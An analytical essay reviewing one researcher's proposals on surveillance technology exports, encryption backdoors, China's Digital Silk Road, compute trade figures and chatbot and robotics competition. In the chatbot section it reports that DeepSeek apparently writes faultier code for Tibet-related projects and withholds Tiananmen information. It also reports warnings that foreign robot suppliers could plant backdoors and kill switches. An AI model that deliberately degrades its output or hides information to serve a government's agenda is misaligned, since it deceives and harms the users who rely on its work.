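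The most specific demand is a ban on real-time police access to brain data and to personal data from immersive systems such as virtual reality headsets. As worded, the ban would not stop police from obtaining a stored recording the next day. If the concern is that such data give clues to a person's mental state, stored data need protection too.

### Encryption and lawful access

A backdoor is a deliberate way for the authorities to get around encryption. One form is key escrow, in which companies keep copies of users' keys and share them with the government. Weber has opposed backdoors since 2019, when he criticised an Australian law that undermined end-to-end encryption. In 2023 he and Wright called for post-quantum encryption to be free of backdoors too, and in 2025 he warned that the switch to new algorithms might give governments a new opportunity to add them.

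The police have a serious case that a company's design decision should not override a parliament and a court. A judge can authorise officers to search a house or tap a telephone, but the same order has no effect on a message that the provider can't read. In April 2024, 32 European police chiefs argued that society should not have to choose between privacy and public safety. They warned that end-to-end encryption stops companies from noticing abuse and police from getting evidence. That can mean that nobody finds a film of a child being abused.

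Messages can be valuable evidence for police. In 2020, French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and by June 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 resulting arrests. Police can also argue that hacking is a poor substitute for lawful access, because it is slow and relies on unpatched security flaws.

In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap on police access to data. The Commission promised better decryption tools for Europol from 2030 and a plan for technologies that would give lawful access to encrypted data. A separate proposal from 2022 would let authorities order messaging services to search for child abuse material. The European Parliament wanted to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages, and in November 2025 the member states dropped compulsory scanning from their own position.

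Weber and Wright answer that a backdoor would also help Chinese and Russian intelligence. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information that US police had requested under court orders. Nobody has yet shown how to give the police of 27 countries access and reliably keep everyone else out. Jančiūtė and De Haro (2026), in *Encryption debates, regulation thereof and the implications for the quantum-safe cryptography transition*, add that the claim that encryption seriously hampers the fight against crime is "yet to be substantiated". In the EncroChat case, messages helped the police, who were able to get them without weakening everybody's phone.

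Weber also replies that police can use metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where, which he calls "often more useful" than the content of messages. This is plausible when investigators want to map a gang or place a suspect near a crime, but much less convincing when they have to prove what people agreed to do, or when the content is itself the crime, as with abuse images. Weber does not support "often" with a comparison of cases solved using metadata and cases solved using content.

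If metadata are as revealing as Weber says, an authoritarian government can identify the contacts of the activists he wants to protect without reading their messages. Post-quantum encryption will not prevent this. Signal keeps almost no metadata, so police who rely on such records have a reason to demand that services store more. The European Commission's roadmap already includes new rules on data retention, although the EU's highest court struck down an earlier retention law in 2014.

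## Offering alternatives to China's Digital Silk Road

Weber also wants democracies to sell products of their own, because export rules and better encryption don't help a mayor who wants fewer traffic jams and less crime and has a cheap offer from Huawei. In 2023 he had in mind smart cities that protect privacy, and by 2025 a wider range of technologies with privacy built in. His July 2026 papers are about exporting chips, computers and AI, and focus more on Europe's place in the world market than on people under surveillance.

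### What China offers

The Digital Silk Road, which dates from 2015, is the digital part of China's Belt and Road Initiative and covers networks, cloud services, smart cities and AI. It has no official master plan, according to *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Chinese officials and companies now rarely use the name, because a link to the state became a liability abroad. Beijing sets broad priorities and companies do most of the work, sometimes adding the label to projects they already began, as Thibaut (2026) explains in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, written for DFRLab.

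Chinese companies increasingly sell in bundles. If a city buys its mobile network from a Chinese supplier, the most compatible cloud service may come from the same supplier, and so may the traffic system that runs on the cloud. Each purchase makes the next one more convenient and switching suppliers more expensive. Low prices, software in local languages and AI packages that need few chips add to the appeal. Many governments bought Chinese networks long ago. By 2021, according to Thibaut, Huawei had built half of Africa's 3G networks and roughly 70 percent of its 4G networks.

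Democracies have promised a lot of money in response. The G7 countries announced a 600 billion dollar infrastructure partnership, but by October 2025 the United States had mobilised only a tenth of that sum. The EU's Global Gateway programme has a budget of 300 billion euros. Weber complains that its digital projects are mostly submarine cables and wi-fi networks, which China has been building for decades.

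### From smart cities to the digital euro

In *China's smart cities and the future of geopolitics*, Weber (2023) asked democracies to promote privacy-friendly "turnkey" smart cities, complete systems that a city can switch on and use. These systems would have to compete worldwide and still give police tools to deal with threats. He did not describe such a system or say who would pay to develop it.

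Western companies were already selling smart-city systems at the time. According to Weber, IBM was working in Jakarta while Huawei supplied Bandung, also in Indonesia, and IBM and Cisco had customers in India. Buyers therefore had a choice of supplier, but they lacked a product that limited what its owner could do with the data.

In 2025 Weber widened the proposal to a "technological ecosystem" with democratic values built in. His main example is digital money. China's state currency, the e-CNY, requires a mobile phone number, which lets the authorities trace payments to a person. For children and old people without smartphones, the account can be stored on an identity card. The European Central Bank's design for a digital euro would replace names with codes in the records of online payments, and would let two people near each other pay offline, much as with cash. The e-CNY also has an offline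 option, but Weber found little information on how it would keep users anonymous.

The digital euro's offline payments would protect privacy better than its online ones, because whoever holds the key to the online payments' codes can turn them back into names. Privacy online would therefore depend on the law and on who keeps the key. The digital euro could show other central banks that state money doesn't have to expose every purchase, but it is a currency for Europeans and would not give people in Uganda or Thailand another way to pay. The cryptocurrency bank run by Myanmar's shadow government, which Weber mentions, comes closer to doing so. It lets the shadow government raise money for the resistance outside the junta's financial system.

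His other example is federated learning, a way of training AI on data that stay where they are. Ten hospitals could train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. The method protects the people in the training data, but a face recognition system trained this way could still be used to identify people.

### The "Shenzhen effect"

In January 2026 Weber argued that Europe needs products as well as laws. His chapter in *China's Development Playbook* (Juvonen, Mantoiu and colleagues, 2026), a report for the European Democracy Hub, starts with the "Brussels effect". Foreign companies that handle Europeans' data have to follow EU privacy law, and some change how they work as a result. Weber contrasts this with a "Shenzhen effect", named after the city where Huawei has its headquarters. Chinese companies design products to meet the demand for control at home, then sell them abroad.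 DeepSeek's chatbot, for instance, withholds information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre from foreign users too.

Weber proposes that, in the long term, the EU export smart cities that meet democratic standards, for example by "siloing" data. Traffic footage, electricity readings and municipal records would stay in separate systems, so an operator could not combine them to follow one person through the day. He admits this is ambitious and that European products need time to become competitive.

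As a short-term measure, Weber proposes a European fund for what he calls freedom-enhancing technologies, starting at 10 to 20 million euros a year, to complement the American Open Technology Fund. His earlier papers did not specify funding for such tools. The proposed amount is at most half a percent of the roughly 4 billion euros that, according to Juvonen and colleagues, European donors spend each year on core democracy support. The fund would pay for tools for people under surveillance, so it wouldn't depend on finding a government that wants a less intrusive camera network.

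Weber also proposes that the EU add digital surveillance to its existing democracy programmes. Opposition members of parliament from Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia could meet to compare Chinese projects in their regions, and local journalists could learn to recognise surveillance equipment. He cites a planned two billion dollar Chinese smart city on Fuga Island in the Philippines as evidence. Senator Leila de Lima called for its cancellation in 2019, and it was never built. A Chinese plan for Daru, in Papua New Guinea, was also never carried out, perhaps because of Australian concern. A third project, in Mauritius, went ahead despite objections from Indian intelligence.

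These cases suggest that public scrutiny can help stop a project, but the objections were about military security. Fuga lies beside the channel between the Philippines and Taiwan, and Daru has a landing station for a submarine cable. A camera network in an inland capital would probably cause much less alarm.

### Exporting chips and computers

By July 2026 Weber had turned to compute, meaning the chips, computers and parts that supply processing power, including for AI. In *Marginalizing Europe*, Weber and Laha (2026) used Chinese customs records to identify who buys it from China. They examined exports under four product codes, both in total and to 17 countries: the G7, Southeast Asia's six largest economies, and Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa.

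Exports under the four codes rose 37 percent, from 1.17 trillion yuan in 2021 to 1.603 trillion (206.5 billion euros) in 2025. The brief's summary incorrectly gives the increase as 43.5 percent.

| Customs code | Goods | Increase, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 854231 | Processors and related chips | 171 billion yuan (50%) |
| 854232 | Memory chips | 177 billion yuan (36%) |
| 847330 | Computer parts and accessories | 68 billion yuan (about 30%) |
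| 847150 | Computers, including servers | 15 billion yuan (11%) |

The four amounts in the last column must be increases, though Weber and Laha present them as totals for 2025. They add up to 431 billion yuan, almost exactly the overall rise of 433 billion.

Higher prices account for some of the growth, since the number of units rose less than their total value. China still imports far more compute than it exports, and the gap narrowed by only about 6 percent in the period.

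The codes cover much more than AI, including desktop computers, cooling fans and keyboards, and Weber and Laha say they do not know what share of these goods is for AI. The figures do not measure the spread of surveillance, because none of the codes covers surveillance cameras and the brief leaves out software. Customs records also count exports from foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's memory chip plant in Xi'an.

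Among the 17 countries, Vietnam was the largest customer in 2025 with 205 billion yuan, followed by Malaysia with 97 billion, the United States with 54 billion and India with 53 billion. The other 13 each bought less than India, so at least 500 billion yuan of exports, nearly a third, went to places outside the sample. The sample leaves out Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan, all important in the chip trade.

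Weber and Laha conclude that Vietnam and Malaysia are probably already in China's technological sphere of influence, Weber's term for countries whose technology depends on one outside power. The trade figures are weak evidence for this because they include goods that pass through the two countries without making their own networks depend on China. According to the brief, much of what China sends them gets minor processing there and then goes on to the United States, partly to avoid American tariffs.

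The brief has a better example of how such ties can matter. In August 2025 a Malaysian chip company and a Chinese one announced a plan to buy Lumileds, a Dutch maker of automotive semiconductors. The United States, which regards Lumileds' products as dual-use, refused approval on security grounds.

The German figures do not fit the brief's title very well. China's compute surplus with Germany fell from about 8.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 2.7 billion in 2025, as Chinese purchases from Germany more than doubled. Germany may lose these sales as Chinese carmakers develop their own chips, but it had not lost them by 2025.

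Weber and Laha make three main recommendations. European chip policy, which has concentrated on production for domestic use, should include exports. Europe should draw Southeast Asian countries into a supplier network that can compete with China's, and treat this as more important than increasing sales there. Europe should also choose priority regions for its exports of compute and AI, such as the Balkans, Eastern Europe, North Africa and possibly the Middle East. They want funding and projects to start soon, without long strategy papers first.

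Speed may be hard to achieve in Asia. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes the EU's digital partnerships there as fragmented and without a common structure, and recommends starting with joint research because it causes fewer disputes than trade. How much influence sales bring is also uncertain. Hung, in *AI Export and Digital Silk Road*, compared Southeast Asian countries' imports of Chinese AI up to 2017 with their Digital Silk Road projects from 2018 to 2020. A country's economic competitiveness explained the projects better than its earlier imports did, but this result is tentative because the region has so few countries.

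The brief sets no privacy or human rights conditions for European exports, although such conditions were the point of Weber's 2023 proposal. This is a serious omission because several authoritarian governments in North Africa and the Middle East could use European servers to analyse surveillance data.

### Chatbots and robots

In *The Geopolitics of AI App Exports*, Weber (2026) applied the idea of spheres of influence to chatbots. He wrote it for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal FDP party. He counted downloads from Google's app store up to the end of April 2026. American apps had 1.35 billion, Chinese apps 205 million and Vibe, from the French company Mistral, 1.26 million. The Chinese share was about 13 percent overall but reached 47 percent in the Philippines, 38 percent in Indonesia and Peru, and 30 percent in Mexico.

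Dola, a chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, accounted for most of the Chinese downloads, with 144 million to DeepSeek's 58 million. ByteDance advertised it heavily, running more than 400 different advertisements in Mexico in October 2025 alone, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *America Leads, China Is Catching Up, Europe Is Falling Behind*.

People may download an app without using it regularly, especially after a campaign like that. The download count also leaves out iPhones, websites and Chinese models inside other companies' products. Surveys of users would be a useful check. *KI aus China?* (2026), from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, reports that among German companies that use AI, 2 percent use DeepSeek and 1 percent use Alibaba's Qwen. That fits Weber's picture of Chinese weakness in Europe, but it doesn't show whether people in Manila use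 Dola every day.

Weber thinks that AI makes outside control more subtle, because a system can apply a government's wishes in situations nobody foresaw. He cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek writes faulty code more often for projects connected with Tibet. He attributes this to Communist Party instructions to align AI with the party's values. The foundation is more careful and speaks of "indications". The pattern alone doesn't show whether the faults are deliberate or a side effect of training a model to avoid the subject.

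Weber recommends that Europe ally with countries such as South Korea and Canada to make up for its weakness in the most advanced models, and prioritize "embodied AI", or AI in robots and other machines. He argues that Europe has strong robotics companies and so starts from a better position than it did with chatbots. Whoever supplies the apps that control the robots will also win market share, so good hardware won't be enough.

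Europe is better placed in robotics than in chatbots, where it is weak, but it faces formidable competition from China. China made about 15,000 humanoid robots in 2025, more than 150 times as many as Europe, according to *Der Aufstieg der Roboter* (2026) from AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. It also holds about two thirds of the world's robotics patents. Weber co-wrote *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which documents the Chinese state's support for the field. MERICS's *Embodied AI* points out that China's humanoid robots depend on Nvidia's chips and software, but this gives leverage to the United States rather than Europe.

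Security is perhaps the better reason for Europe to make its own robots. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that a dominant foreign supplier could install backdoors and kill switches to monitor its customers' economies or shut down parts of them. Weber has the same concern about connected cars.

### Two other ways to compete

Chilukuri and Scanlon agree that the United States and its allies should compete, but want them to be selective. They write that a strategy of trying to stop Chinese technology everywhere is "doomed to fail" and that much of that technology is harmless. They name six priorities: submarine cables, mobile networks, satellites, data centres and cloud services, AI, and smart cities. They would concentrate on security partners such as the Philippines, Indonesia, Kenya and Egypt.

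Their proposals are on a far larger scale than Weber's fund. They would quadruple the lending limit of the US government's development bank to 240 billion dollars. To address lock-in, they also propose that embassies find out when each country will need to replace its equipment and have an alternative ready by then, because a city that has to buy new cameras anyway loses much less by changing supplier.

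They also want the American AI Exports Program, which the Trump administration started in July 2025, to prioritise smart-city systems that respect democratic values. A year later the programme was still in its early stages, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by GPPi, a think tank in Berlin.

Chilukuri and Scanlon concede that Washington can't easily warn others about dependence on Beijing while it uses tariffs and export controls as leverage. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation describes a case in which the US government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so many more people lost access than the government had intended, including companies that had built their work around the models. A buyer in Jakarta who chooses an American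 supplier may therefore be replacing one dependence with another.

Thibaut advises democracies to appeal to what buyers want by talking about development, jobs and health care, because many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America respond less to "safety" or "democratic values" alone. She says democracies should offer finance, training and infrastructure together, and avoid presenting the offer as a contest with China. She also suggests sharing open-source designs for public digital services, such as Estonia's.

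Weber wrote in 2023 that cities have limited control over their systems, whoever supplies them, because few can inspect anything so complicated. With open-source software, a city can at least hire someone to inspect the code, and it can change contractors without starting again. This makes the government less dependent on its supplier, but it doesn't make citizens any safer from their government, since an interior ministry can adapt open code too.

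### Would a rival supplier reduce repression?

Weber's own example of Lenovo's video search system for Barcelona, which runs on American software from Nvidia, shows that the supplier's nationality may matter little to the people on camera. An authoritarian government could buy the same system and use it to look for people carrying placards. Its police could run the same search if a European company replaced Lenovo and kept the Nvidia software.

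Weber considers this objection in his January 2026 chapter and accepts that European cameras record just as Chinese ones do. He replies that Chinese equipment carries features from its home market. Some of it could identify Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. It also tends to have weaker cybersecurity. China requires backdoor access in equipment for domestic use, and exported equipment may have it too. Huawei allegedly ordered a backdoor in Lahore's surveillance system that would have given it access to information about Pakistani officials and citizens.

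These are good reasons to avoid a Chinese supplier, but most of them concern what Beijing can see. They matter a great deal to a Uyghur or a Chinese dissident in Thailand, whom Beijing might trace through local cameras. But a Ugandan opposition politician has more to fear from the Ugandan police, who would get the same footage from European cameras.

The supplier's behaviour after the sale can matter more. In Uganda, Huawei staff helped the authorities get into opposition figures' phones, and the government used what it learned to prevent rallies and make arrests. A European company that refused such requests would have made this harder. But European companies have not always refused, as the sales of FinFisher's spyware suggest, and a government that expects a refusal can choose another supplier.

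Demand is the larger difficulty for Weber's proposal. He says that authoritarian leaders buy Chinese surveillance equipment by choice, because they want the control it offers. Ecuador's officials saw the security system for the 2008 Beijing Olympics and then imported equipment for a national network. A ruler who wants to combine every record about an opponent will see siloed data as a defect. The trade study by Beraja and colleagues gives Weber only limited support on this point. Purchases from China rose with unrest while purchases from the United States did not, but election quality declined among buyers from either country.

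A privacy-friendly package is more likely to succeed where the buyer mainly wants a service. Nairobi and Mombasa bought Huawei's systems largely to reduce crime, though whether crime fell is disputed. Kenya's cities might accept a system that keeps records separate if it cost the same and worked as well. Such limits could be valuable in a swing state because the next government would have to remove them before it could misuse the data.

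Somebody would still have to stop the purchasing government from removing these safeguards. A contract could forbid it, but a foreign company will rarely sue an interior ministry. The supplier could keep the power to switch the system off, but the city would then have the kind of dependence on a foreign company that Weber warns against. Independent courts, or auditors who can read the system's logs, would work better, but the countries where the danger is greatest are the least likely to have them.
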